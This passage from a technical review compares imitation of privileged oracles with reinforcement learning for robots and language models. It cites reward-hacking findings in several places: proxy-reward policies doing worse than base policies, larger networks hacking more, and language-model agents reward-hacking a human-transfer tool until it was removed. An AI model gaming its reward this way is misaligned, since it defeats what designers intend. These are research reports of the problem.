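| Critic sees the full state | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Critic sees only images | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| DAgger from a full-state oracle | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Behaviour cloning from the same kind of oracle | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Five trials is a small sample, but the gap between 15 successes and DAgger's 3 is large. The oracle had solved the tasks perfectly in simulation. DAgger's student learned faster at first in simulation, then levelled off at a lower return.

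The reward needed almost no design. The robot got 1 point when the block was close enough to its target and nothing otherwise. Such a rare reward is hard to learn from, so Pinto and colleagues put their effort into making success easier to find. They used hindsight replay, which stores a failed attempt again as if the place the block ended up had been the goal. Without it, the robot failed all 15 real trials. For the simulated picking task, they also started half of the training episodes with the block already in the gripper.

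A student with memory needs a critic that also receives that memory. In the Tiger-Treasure problem, looking and waiting both leave the tiger where it was. A critic that receives only the tiger's position assigns the same value whether or not the student has looked, so it can't value looking correctly.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, give the critic both the privileged facts and the student's memory. Their method, asymmetric advantage-weighted regression, is a weighted form of behaviour cloning. It multiplies the cloning loss for each recorded action by

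exp( A(s, z, a) / β )

where s is the true state, z is what the student remembers, and the advantage A is how much better action a is than the average action in the data there. With β = 1, an action with an advantage of 1 gets a weight of 2.7, and one with an advantage of −1 gets 0.37. The student therefore copies the better parts of imperfect demonstrations. It can then practise by itself, and the critic weights the actions it tries in the same way.

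In one simulated task, a robot had to use a camera on its wrist to find an object and pick it up. A student that copied a privileged oracle learned quickly but stopped improving at a success rate of about 80 per cent. The oracle always went straight for the object, so the student learned to go to the middle of the table, and it failed when the object was in a corner outside the camera's view. A student trained with a privileged critic learned to scan the table and succeeded every time.

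Hu and colleagues also trained real robots, without a simulator. In one task, an arm had to pick up an object using only its joint positions and an estimate of where the object had started. Training used 100 imperfect demonstrations and about 1,200 steps of practice. The arm picked up the object 89 per cent of the time when the critic had privileged information, compared with 55 per cent when it did not and 41 per cent for plain cloning.

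In four other tasks, a robot searched shelves and cabinets with its wrist camera, then switched to π₀, a general-purpose robot policy, to grasp what it had found. The robot succeeded 40 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 33 per cent when π₀ did the searching as well. A hand-programmed search of every hiding place succeeded 22 to 45 per cent of the time and was slightly better on one task, but took about three to seven times as many steps.

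All the simulated tasks used a simple reward for success, while all five real tasks used dense rewards, which give feedback throughout the episode. The real robots couldn't practise for as long, so the researchers had to design more of the reward. Training the real robots also required extra information, such as the output of an object detector.

### Inferring a reward instead of writing one

If no reward is available, the student can try to infer one from the oracle's behaviour. But an oracle that never looks for the tiger gives no evidence about the penalty for looking. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may assign a low reward to every action the oracle avoided, including the ones the student needs.

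Vuorio and colleagues divide the problem into three stages. First, the program infers a distribution over possible rewards from the demonstrations, accounting for the oracle's knowledge of the hidden fact. Then the designer adds a prior on the penalty for exploring, which applies to a chosen set of situations, such as those the agent reaches by looking. Finally, the program finds the policy with the highest expected reward given the agent's changing belief. This policy can include looking because it doesn't copy the oracle's actions.

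The first stage matters because the hidden fact can explain an otherwise odd choice. In one test, the better path was usually closed, so the oracle usually took a path with a penalty. A program that ignored the closures inferred the wrong reward, and its policy did worse. When the program inferred which path had been open, its policy matched one trained on the true reward.

The penalty for exploring doesn't always have to be set precisely. In the Tiger-Treasure problem, opening a door at random is worth 55 points less on average than opening the correct one. If looking always reveals the tiger and the agent must eventually open a door, it should look once for any penalty between 0 and 55 points. In a maze with pixel observations and less reliable clues, Vuorio and colleagues found that a middle range of penalty settings produced about the same behaviour as a hand-written reward. When the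 penalty was too low, the agent explored for too long, and when it was too high, the agent guessed.

This remedy needs less reward information than the others, but the designer must still supply the features from which the reward is built, the reward's highest and lowest values, and the cost of exploring. The method also needs a simulator and the probabilities of the hidden facts. The experiments were all on small problems and used exact calculations of the agent's belief. The designer must also list in advance the situations where exploring is possible, so the student can learn to press the light switch only if the designer thought to include it.

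## Which does better in direct comparisons, imitation or reinforcement learning?

Two controlled studies on simulated robots compared imitating an oracle with using reinforcement learning to train the student directly on the reward. Imitation did much better on tasks that are hard to learn from images, while reinforcement learning did better when strong random disturbances kept pushing the robot off course. Both studies assumed the reward was correct, so they didn't test the main advantage claimed for imitation, that it protects the student from a bad reward.

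### Sixteen tasks learned from camera images

*When Should We Prefer State-to-Visual DAgger Over Visual Reinforcement Learning?* (Mu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods on 16 tasks. Eight use robot arms, three use a simulated hand, and five involve moving or balancing simple simulated bodies.

The imitation method first used reinforcement learning to train an oracle on the simulator's exact state, including object positions. It then used DAgger to train a student that saw only camera images. The student chose every action in this stage, and its loss was the squared difference between its commands and the oracle's. It did much better when it trained on labels from earlier rounds as well as the newest ones, probably because the older data added variety. Each round of training ended as soon as the loss fell below a set level, which saved time and reduced overfitting.

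For reinforcement learning, Mu and colleagues used a version of the asymmetric actor-critic that Pinto and colleagues introduced, in which the critic sees the exact state and the student sees images. Imitation and reinforcement learning therefore both used privileged information in training, and they also had the same underlying algorithm and dense rewards. This version of the actor-critic did better than a leading method of learning from images on three of the four tasks with published results for that method.

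The table gives averages over three training runs. The first 11 rows are success rates in per cent, and the last five are returns out of 1,000. A lead counts as clear if the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two methods don't overlap.

| Task | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Clear lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 98.1 | 99.6 | reinforcement learning |
| Stack two cubes | 95.8 | 94.5 | neither |
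| Open a drawer | 95.7 | 43.7 | imitation |
| Pick the right object from a clutter | 23.0 | 6.3 | imitation |
| Turn a tap | 73.9 | 71.6 | neither |
| Pick up a single household object | 59.7 | 57.3 | neither |
| Insert a peg in a hole | 70.8 | 0 | imitation |
| Lift a bucket with two arms | 75.3 | 20.2 | imitation |
| Hammer a nail | 99.0 | 76.2 | imitation |
| Turn a pen in the hand | 83.7 | 10.5 | imitation |
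| Move a ball with the hand | 48.8 | 0 | imitation |
| Two-legged walker: run | 771 | 812 | reinforcement learning |
| Six-link swimmer: reach a target | 509 | 594 | reinforcement learning |
| One-legged hopper: hop | 265 | 261 | neither |
| Double pendulum: swing up | 537 | 536 | neither |
| Humanoid: walk | 296 | 92 | imitation |

Imitation has a clear lead on eight tasks and reinforcement learning on three. Reinforcement learning's largest lead is 85 points out of 1,000, in swimming, while imitation often succeeded at two tasks where reinforcement learning always failed. Each task had only three runs, so the intervals are rough.

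Mu and colleagues called a task easy if reinforcement learning on the exact state converged within 4 million steps, and hard otherwise. Imitation did much better than reinforcement learning on the hard tasks, and about the same or slightly worse on the easy ones. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold is not rigorous. It measures how long the oracle takes to learn, which is not quite the same as how hard the task is to learn from images.

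Their explanation is that an oracle with a small network can solve the hard tasks when it has the exact state and dense rewards, while learning from images by trial and error struggles. They suspect that the noisy learning signal from early exploration disrupts the training of the image network, but they did not test this.

Pinto and colleagues found the opposite with a real robot arm, which succeeded in all 15 trials when trained with a privileged critic and in 3 when trained with DAgger. Their experiment used a rare reward and a different learning algorithm, and it trained students in simulation before testing them on the real arm, so it's hard to say which difference matters. Mu and colleagues' results, which cover more tasks, do show that a privileged critic is not always the better use of privileged information.

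### Stability, samples and time

Imitation also gave steadier results. Its confidence interval was narrower on 10 of the 16 tasks, and on two of the other six, reinforcement learning's interval was narrower only because every run failed completely. During training, reinforcement learning's success rate fluctuated on the drawer and hammer tasks, and on the pen task the student lost skill it had gained. It is easier to choose when to stop training if performance stays level after it peaks.

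Imitation did not clearly take fewer simulator steps than reinforcement learning. The count has to include the oracle's training, and on easy tasks imitation's total was no lower. On hard tasks imitation looked more efficient, but mainly because reinforcement learning never reached the same performance. Poddar and colleagues found much larger savings, up to about 100-fold, but their tasks required memory and search, and they did not count the practice their oracles needed.

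Imitation saved computing time on most tasks, including easy ones, because only its second stage uses images. How much it saves depends on the simulator's rendering speed and on the networks, but the first stage should take less computing time than training on images in most settings.

None of these tasks tests the student's ability to search for something hidden. In the navigation experiments by Weihs and colleagues, where the student had to look for an object, reinforcement learning alone ended up performing much better than imitation alone.

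### When images show almost everything

Song and colleagues studied cases between these two, where recent images show most of the state but not all of it. Their reinforcement learning used no privileged information. They say the same was true in Mu and colleagues' comparison, but the critic there received the state.

Earlier theory covered the case where the last L observations and actions always identify the state. In that case, learning without privileged information can require a number of samples that grows as Aᴸ, where A is the number of possible actions. With 4 actions and L = 10, Aᴸ is about a million. If the learner sees the state in training, as in the method of Cai and colleagues, the number of samples grows only polynomially, however large L is.

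Song and colleagues doubted that real images are this informative. They trained a network to predict a simulated robot's state from up to five recent images. On a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of about 1, the error was 0.006 for the angle of a humanoid's left elbow but 0.82 for the speed at which its left ankle was turning. Errors were largest at the start of an episode. A better network might have made smaller errors, so this doesn't prove that the images lacked the information.

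They therefore used two measures of what a student doesn't know. The *decodability error* is how unsure the student still is after using everything it has observed:

εₜ = E[ 1 − maxₛ bₜ(s) ]

where bₜ(s) is the belief in state s at step t. If the student is 90 per cent sure of one state, its error at that moment is 0.1. Now suppose the student computes its belief correctly, draws a state from it at every step, and does what the oracle would do in that state. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, then

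J(oracle) − J(student) ≤ 2 Σₜ εₜ

An error of 0.001 at each of 100 steps would therefore cost at most 0.2.

The *belief contraction error* measures how much information the student loses by ignoring older observations and actions. It compares the correct belief about the state with a belief that starts from no information about the state L steps ago and uses only the observations and actions since then. If the two beliefs are close, a short window of recent images is enough for reinforcement learning.

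The two errors can differ greatly. Suppose someone rolls a die at every step, and the student sees each roll through a smudged window. Earlier rolls give no information about the present one, so forgetting them does no harm and the belief contraction error is zero. But the student is still unsure what the die shows, so the decodability error is not zero, and a longer memory can't reduce it.

### Bounds for a sensor that is sometimes wrong

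To compare the two errors exactly, Song and colleagues defined the *perturbed Block MDP*. At each step, the observation identifies the state with probability 1 − δ. Otherwise it can be anything, including an observation that normally indicates another state. For a position sensor that is right 99 per cent of the time, δ is 0.01.

With S possible states, the belief contraction error is at most

2 √S · (8δ)^(L/2)

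For S = 100 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.13 with a window of four observations and less than 0.001 with eight. It holds whether or not actions have random effects. Song and colleagues use it to show that reinforcement learning can get closer to the best possible student as the window grows, with a loss that shrinks in proportion to (8δ)^(L/3).

The result for imitation depends on randomness. If actions have no random effects, each correct observation narrows the belief and the robot's movement never spreads it out again, so the student is seriously unsure only in the first few steps. A variant of DAgger that trains a separate policy for each time step then loses at most

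c·δ + 2T √S · (8δ)^(L/2)

compared with the oracle, where c is a constant. In the same example with T = 100, the second term is 0.08 for a window of eight and 0.007 for ten. The first term comes from the uncertain early steps, so it doesn't grow with the length of the episode, but a longer window doesn't remove it either.

If the state changes at random, the student may stay unsure of it. Song and colleagues prove this with a problem much like the die example, where the oracle takes a different action for every state. A student that misreads the state 1 per cent of the time matches the oracle for 100 steps in a row only 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), however long its window is.

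This does not prove that reinforcement learning would earn more reward in that problem. The result compares the student with an oracle that sees everything, while the guarantee for reinforcement learning is relative to the best student, which also has to look through the smudged window. Reinforcement learning does better only where copying wastes information the student has. For example, a copying student that is 60 per cent sure of a four and 40 per cent sure of a five says "five" 40 per cent of the time, although always saying "four" would be right more often.

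The theory also doesn't show that imitation needs less data or computing time than reinforcement learning, since both guarantees require amounts that grow exponentially with the window. The argument that imitation needs less is based on experiments.

### Walking with and without motor noise

Song and colleagues tested a simulated two-legged walker that had to run, and a simulated dog and humanoid that had to walk. They used the same reinforcement learning algorithm to train the oracle, which saw the exact state, and the student that learned without an oracle, which saw images. Students normally saw the last three images. They repeated each experiment five times and report the returns as graphs, so the rankings are clearer than the exact scores.

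Without added randomness, DAgger's student received the highest reward on all three tasks. It also took less time to train than the reinforcement learning student, even counting the oracle's training. Behaviour cloning was competitive for the walker but fell behind for the dog and the humanoid.

The researchers then added random noise to every motor command for the humanoid and the dog. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, on commands that normally range from −1 to 1. At the higher noise levels, reinforcement learning did better than DAgger, and its lead generally grew with the noise. The researchers also varied the window from two to four images. Longer windows made reinforcement learning take longer to train and sometimes improved its performance, but they did not help DAgger.

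The theory predicts this pattern, which probably arises because noise keeps changing the limbs' speeds. The oracle receives these speeds exactly, but the student can barely observe them, so the oracle's corrections depend on information the student has to estimate.

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than for the ranking. Song and colleagues estimated the belief contraction error by comparing networks given two to five images with one given ten. The estimate fell only slightly with more images. It was highest for the dog, the task on which reinforcement learning lost the least reward, so the error can't explain why reinforcement learning does better on some tasks than on others. The noise was also artificial, and a robot on loose gravel might behave differently.

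### Longer episodes

The same study measured how the student's loss grew as episodes lengthened from 50 to 450 steps. It scaled the rewards so that longer episodes could not earn more in total, and divided the loss by the student's average error in predicting the oracle's commands. This ratio rose steeply with episode length for behaviour cloning and less steeply for DAgger.

Foster and colleagues had found almost no such growth for cloning on a similar walking task, but their student could represent the oracle's policy exactly. Song and colleagues conclude that the growth may come mainly from the student's inability to represent the oracle, rather than from too little data. This agrees with the earlier bound for a student that can't match its oracle, because part of that bound grows with T no matter how much data there is.

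DAgger's loss probably grew more slowly because a walking robot can often recover from a bad step. If a designer can use only recordings, missing information is therefore a bigger problem in long tasks than in short ones.

### Oracles trained with extra noise

Song and colleagues also found a simple way to make an oracle easier to copy. They trained several oracles for the humanoid and the dog, each with a different amount of motor noise, from 0.1 to 0.5. They then used DAgger to train a student from each oracle in an environment where the noise was always 0.2.

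Some oracles trained with more noise were better teachers than the oracle trained at 0.2, even though that one should be the best in that environment. Their students earned more reward, by a large margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. These students could also predict their oracles' commands more accurately.

For example, suppose two states look identical to the student. In one, the robot stays upright if it puts its foot anywhere from 0 to 10 cm along a ledge, and in the other, anywhere from 2 to 12 cm. Without noise, nothing pushes the oracle toward the middle of the range, so it might choose 0 cm in the first state and 2 cm in the second. A student that averages these steps at 1 cm and falls in the second state. If noise can move the foot by up to 4 cm either way, the oracle has to aim between 4 and 6 cm in the first state and between 6 and 8 cm in the second, and any average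 of those targets is safe in both states.

Song and colleagues note that noise doesn't always help in this way. Too much noise may leave no position safe, and the oracle's choices could then differ more between similar states. The benefit also disappeared when the student's environment had no noise, where the best teacher was an oracle trained without noise.

This method changes the oracle's policy, whereas adding noise while recording the oracle's episodes only shows the student how to recover. It is simpler than the student-informed training of Messikommer and colleagues because the oracle can finish training before the student exists. But it can only encourage general caution, and gives the oracle no incentive to keep a particular object in the camera's view.

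### When the reward is wrong

Both studies gave the oracle and the reinforcement learning student the same reward. Song and colleagues also scored the students by that reward, so a student that exploited it would have scored well. Mu and colleagues scored 11 of their tasks by success rate, which could reveal a student that earned dense rewards without completing the task. But their oracles had learned from the same dense rewards, so the comparison still doesn't show what happens when only one method depends on a bad reward.

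A limited search found no experiment that compares reinforcement learning on a misspecified reward with imitation of a sound privileged oracle, scoring both on what the designer wants. The closest studies test part of this comparison.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares reinforcement learning on a proxy reward with a base policy, a reasonable policy the designer already has. In the traffic simulation, for example, the base policy follows a common model of human driving. A result counts as reward hacking if training on the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy. Three of the five tasks come from Pan and colleagues. Laidlaw and colleagues changed the insulin task so that the true reward was the patient's health and the proxy prioritized the cost of insulin, which makes the failure harder to dispute.

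The table gives the true reward, as the median of five runs. Higher is better, so −0.93 is better than −2.28.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the proxy, kept near the base policy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
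| Language model with a learned reward | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Robot watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, reinforcement learning on the proxy reward did worse than the base policy in every task, while training on the true reward did better than the base policy in all four tasks where they ran it. A student that copied the base policy closely would therefore have beaten reinforcement learning on the proxy. In the traffic task, the student could have scored about 55,000 points of true reward below the base policy and still done better than reinforcement learning on the proxy. However, the experiment didn't include such a student. The researchers also chose tasks in which reward hacking was likely, so the results show how much harm a bad reward can do but not how often it does that harm.

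The fourth column is a compromise between the two methods. Training maximises the proxy minus a penalty for visiting situations and taking actions that are rare under the base policy. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and let χ² measure how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's. If the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does, then

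true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

with each gain measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. For r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, the square root is 0.3. If the proxy rises by 0.5, the true reward must rise by at least 0.25.

This compromise beat the base policy in all five tasks, which pure copying can't be expected to do. But the table uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward in each case, and a designer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength another way. Penalizing only the difference in actions did not reliably improve on the base policy in the pandemic and insulin tasks. Small differences in each insulin dose could still add up to dangerous glucose levels, just as a cloned student's small mistakes can take it far from its oracle's path.

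### Corrections combined with an imperfect reward

*Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compares reinforcement learning on a proxy reward with learning from action labels. In its highway-driving simulation, the proxy rewards ranged from a detailed reward for speed and lane changes to only a penalty for crashing. A labeller corrected at most 1 per cent of the student's actions. In most tests the labeller was a program that had learned from a hand-weighted reward and had no privileged information.

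Reinforcement learning on the proxy rewards alone was unstable and often learned to drive poorly. Students that learned only from the corrections matched the labeller's speed and lane changes, but a method that used both the corrections and the proxy reward crashed less and travelled farther. In a test with a human labeller, 500 corrections and the crash-only reward, the combined method crashed in 22 per cent of episodes, compared with 41 per cent for behaviour cloning.

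So even a crude reward was useful when labels were scarce. A privileged oracle in a simulator can label every step, which would probably reduce the advantage of using a reward.

Jiang and colleagues also report results for Atari games, but they provide little evidence about bad rewards. The labeller learned from the same proxy reward as the reinforcement learning student, with at least twice as much practice, so a better reward can't explain its better play. Even with this stronger labeller, a version of DAgger scored higher than reinforcement learning in only five of the seven main games with the larger supply of labels and three with the smaller.

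A wrong reward also does less harm in some kinds of reinforcement learning. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) studied methods that learn from a fixed set of recordings and treat unfamiliar actions as risky. On many standard datasets, these methods learned good and safe policies even when every reward was zero or had its sign reversed. Avoiding unfamiliar actions kept the agent close to the recorded behaviour, which was often already good. Because this kind of reinforcement learning behaves partly like imitation, a comparison between the two should specify which kind of reinforcement learning it uses.

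### An experiment that would settle it

Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation would be a good place to test both methods, because its average-speed proxy is known to fail. A useful experiment would train the following students, all with the same limited view of the road, and score them on commute time:

- a student trained by reinforcement learning on average speed, with and without a critic that sees every car
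- a student trained with DAgger to copy an oracle that sees every car and merges sensibly
- a student trained by reinforcement learning on commute time itself, to estimate how well any student can do

The oracle should not learn from the true reward, because a designer who can write that reward could give it to the student directly. A skilled person or a planner with a simple merging rule would be a fairer oracle, and the experiment should count the work of employing the person or building the planner.

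Suppose the best possible student earns V. The copying student earns V − g, where g includes the imitation gap, compounding errors and the oracle's own faults. The student trained on the proxy reward earns V − h, where h includes reward hacking and any failure to learn the task. Imitation is better when g is less than h. Mu et al. and Song et al. compared the two losses but did not use a deliberately wrong reward. Pan et al. and Laidlaw et al. measured the damage from a wrong reward but did not include a copying student.

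The experiment should vary how far the student can see, which mainly changes g, and how wrong the proxy is, which changes h. It should also vary the size of the network. In Pan and colleagues' tests, larger networks often hacked the reward more, whereas a larger student should copy its oracle more accurately, until its only remaining errors come from missing information. If both trends hold in the same task, imitation's advantage will grow with network size. Adding a student that copies an oracle rewarded for average speed would show how much of the exploit a student learns by copying.

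## Does the method carry over to language models?

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so writing an answer is a sequential decision problem. The state is the text so far, which consists of the question, the model's output and any tool results. An action is the next token or, on a coarser scale, a whole tool call. The oracle is often the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as the answer, a hint or the transcript of a successful attempt.

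In mathematics, the privileged information is the answer to the problem. Unlike the position of a cube, which a robot without cameras can't calculate, the answer follows from the question, so a student that reasons well enough could do everything the oracle does. Until it can, it learns an average over the answers it can't rule out, just as it would with a fact it had no way to work out.

### One reward at the end

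The usual way to train a model to reason is reinforcement learning with a program that checks the final answer. A common version, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Every token in an answer then gets the same score:

A = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so every token in a right answer scores 1.73 and every token in a wrong one scores −0.58. If a wrong answer contains 5,000 sound tokens and one mistake, training discourages all of them equally. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

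Imitation is attractive for language models mainly because an oracle can score each token separately, even if the model never gets the question right.

### On-policy self-distillation

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, trained Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 maths problems with worked solutions. Their method, on-policy self-distillation, has four steps:

1. The student reads the question x and writes an answer y of up to 1,024 tokens.
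2. The oracle, a frozen copy of the original model, reads the question, the worked solution z and a request to solve the problem in its own way.
3. At each position n, the program shows the oracle what the student had written up to that point and records the oracle's probability for every possible next token. The oracle itself writes nothing.
4. The program changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the oracle's.

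For an answer of N tokens, the loss is

(1/N) Σₙ D( p_oracle(· | x, z, y₁…yₙ₋₁) ‖ p_student(· | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁) )

where D is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the student is differentiating 3x² + 2x − 5 and has written "6x +". It gives the token "2" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4, while the oracle gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The divergence at this position is 0.95 · log(0.95/0.6) + 0.05 · log(0.05/0.4), or about 0.33, whatever the student goes on to write.

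As in DAgger, the student acts and the oracle labels, but each update uses only new answers. The loss contains no reward. The largest divergences were often at style words such as connectives, rather than at numbers and operators, so Zhao and colleagues capped how much any one possible token could add to the loss. Without the cap, training could collapse.

The table gives average scores in per cent on three sets of competition problems.

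| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Copying the worked solutions | GRPO, best | Self-distillation, 100 steps | Self-distillation, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| 4 billion | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| 8 billion | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The two "best" columns report the highest test scores reached during training, which overstates how well both methods perform. After a fixed 100 steps, self-distillation beat GRPO's best score only for the smallest model. Its clearer advantage is that it generates fewer tokens in training. It used one answer of up to 1,024 tokens per question, whereas GRPO used eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens each, a total limit about 125 times as high. Copying the worked solutions directly (behaviour cloning) made every model worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the solutions'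 concise style, which shortened the models' own reasoning.

Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long passage of working before the answer. The best results came from a student that practised with thinking off and an oracle with thinking on. The oracle therefore had two advantages over the student, the worked solution and the thinking mode.

### Agents that learn from another model's tool calls

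Companies often hide the reasoning of their best models but let users see what the models do. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small model could learn from the actions alone. The oracle's prompt included a record of a stronger model's successful actions. Oracle and student were again one model with two prompts, but this time both could change during training.

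Their main method, π-Distill, trains on attempts made by the oracle. If R is the task reward for a whole attempt, between −1 and 1, the two roles have these objectives:

oracle: average R − β · D(oracle ‖ student)

student: average R, reweighted − β · D(oracle ‖ student)

The reweighting multiplies each reward by the ratio of the student's probability of making that attempt to the oracle's. The penalty in the first line discourages the oracle from taking actions to which the student assigns low probability, much like the penalty Messikommer and colleagues gave their drone's oracle. A number α sets the balance between the two objectives. At α = 1, only the oracle's objective counts, and the student improves only because it shares the oracle's weights.

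The second method is a form of on-policy self-distillation that keeps a reward. The student makes the attempts, and training maximises

average R − β · D(student ‖ oracle)

The researchers trained and tested agents on two sets of tasks. In τ-Bench, an agent serves a shop's customers by calling tools, with 500 tasks for training and 115 for testing. They used another 50 airline tasks to test whether the skill carried over. In Travel Planner, an agent plans trips under constraints, with 45 tasks for training and 180 for testing.

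The stronger model was DeepSeek V3.1. Penaloza and colleagues collected 15,885 of its successful transcripts for the shop and 1,986 for travel, then kept the one with the fewest steps for each task. This gave them privileged information for all 45 travel tasks but only 300 of the 500 shop tasks, and they used ordinary reinforcement learning for the rest. The oracle saw either the tool calls with their arguments, only the tool names, or a hint that the small model had written after reading the transcript.

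The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs, for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Travel, 4B | Travel, 8B | Shop, 4B | Shop, 8B | Airline, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 23.6 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.1 | 27.5 | 15.2 | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| Cloning of actions, then reinforcement learning | 23.3 | 31.3 | 17.6 | 23.5 | 6.0 |
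| Cloning of actions and reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 26.4 | 32.3 | 23.3 | 29.1 | 8.0 |
| Self-distillation with reward | 29.8 | 37.5 | 23.1 | 27.3 | 14.0 |
| π-Distill, student's objective (α = 0) | 28.5 | 40.7 | 25.3 | 31.1 | 12.0 |
| π-Distill, both objectives (α = 0.5) | 33.8 | 41.1 | 22.6 | 30.6 | 7.3 |
| π-Distill, oracle's objective (α = 1) | 28.2 | 44.1 | 22.5 | 29.7 | 9.3 |

For the larger model, every version of π-Distill beat the standard recipe on the travel and shop tasks, even though that recipe also used DeepSeek's written reasoning. The airline results are weak evidence, since the gap between 8 and 14 per cent is three tasks out of 50. DeepSeek itself scored 45.0 per cent on travel and 51.3 per cent in the shop. The best student nearly matched it on travel but remained far behind in the shop. A third model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, never succeeded at first, even with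 the privileged information, so it had to be trained to imitate DeepSeek's transcripts before either method could help.

DeepSeek had no privileged information when it made these transcripts, so it had to look up a customer's number before it could find the order. An oracle that follows such a transcript therefore also demonstrates looking things up, which earlier oracles, such as a planner with the full map, did not.

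More privileged information did not always help π-Distill, whose results tended to fall as the information moved the oracle's initial behaviour further from the student's. Some of the information also lowered the model's success rate before training, and the model had to learn to use it. If the information changed the oracle's behaviour very little, the oracle might learn to ignore it. Self-distillation with a reward usually did best with the most detailed record, the tool calls with their arguments.

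Both methods maximise a task reward, so this experiment still required reward design even with imitation. Penaloza and colleagues deleted the tool for transferring a customer to a human because it consistently led to reward hacking. They also rewrote Travel Planner's scoring, which checked easy constraints before hard ones and had led to unwanted behaviour. They added a penalty for attempts longer than 15,000 tokens. Their comparison with reinforcement learning shows that using privileged information alongside a reward can help a lot, but it doesn't test whether the information can replace the reward.

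Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PR-OPD*, report a less encouraging result. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, a self-distillation baseline left a 3-billion-parameter model at 23.4 per cent, where it had started, while GRPO reached 66.4 per cent. To find out why, they studied a partly trained model that wrote advice for itself after each attempt. On a shopping task, adding this advice to the prompt raised its success rate from 42.2 to 56.2 per cent. But when the model reread its own household attempts with such advice, the probability changed for fewer than a quarter of the tokens and almost none of the action tokens, so a loss based on token probabilities provides little training signal there.

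Their own method keeps the GRPO reward and also trains the student to match the oracle's internal activations. It succeeded in 71.1 per cent of 128 ALFWorld episodes, only six more episodes than GRPO. On the shopping task it scored 67.2 per cent, against 55.5 per cent for GRPO.

### What seeing the answer adds

Starting in August 2026, several studies removed the worked solutions from self-distillation to test whether students improve by learning from them. Training can continue without the solutions because an oracle with thinking on still differs from a student with thinking off.

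Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, also tried giving the oracle the solution to a different problem. The table shows their results for an 8-billion-parameter student with thinking off, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Oracle | Trained on maths | Trained on science |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.6 | 52.8 |
| Thinking off, correct solution | 59.5 | 53.3 |
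| Thinking off, another problem's solution | 67.6 | 53.7 |
| Thinking on, correct solution | 59.4 | 60.7 |
| Thinking on, no solution | 60.3 | 60.8 |

Giving the oracle the solution to a different problem raised the maths score by 32 points, more than giving it the correct solution did, even though the other solution tells it almost nothing about the problem at hand. When the oracle had thinking on, removing the solution made almost no difference. Each figure comes from one training run, and the smaller models gave mixed results. With a thinking oracle, the correct solution improved several competition scores for the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but the smallest model did better on all three science tests when the oracle didn't have the solution.

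A likely explanation is that the student mostly recovers an ability the model already had. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, call this "reasoning arbitrage", where a model in its stronger mode improves the same model in its weaker mode. They did three training runs for each condition and tested the students with thinking off. After 100 steps, students whose oracle saw only the problem scored higher than those whose oracle also saw the solution, by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points for the small, medium and large models. Only the small model's difference could be due to chance. When the students were tested with thinking on, the differences were small and mixed.

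In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) estimated the solution's own contribution more precisely. They wrote six kinds of reference for each of 5,319 problems, ranging from the bare answer to a full record of someone's reasoning. In their main tests, with thinking on, training the small Qwen model without any reference added 1.8 points. Training with wrong answers as the reference added 1.7 points, bare answers and full records each added 2.4, and polished solutions added 3.1. The polished solution's 1.3-point lead over no reference was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for making six comparisons. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the full record added a clearer 2 points halfway through training, but by the end every student was worse than before training.

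The solution does add something when student and oracle both have thinking on, because it is the only difference between them. Without it, the oracle is identical to the student and the loss starts at zero. Qiu and Agarwal found that ordinary self-distillation in this setting left the Qwen models 1.9 to 3.6 points below where they started, while a variant called Purified OPSD left them 0.7 to 1.9 points above. Purified OPSD keeps the target close to the original model's predictions and discounts any preference that the oracle gets from the solution alone.

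### How much of the answer to show

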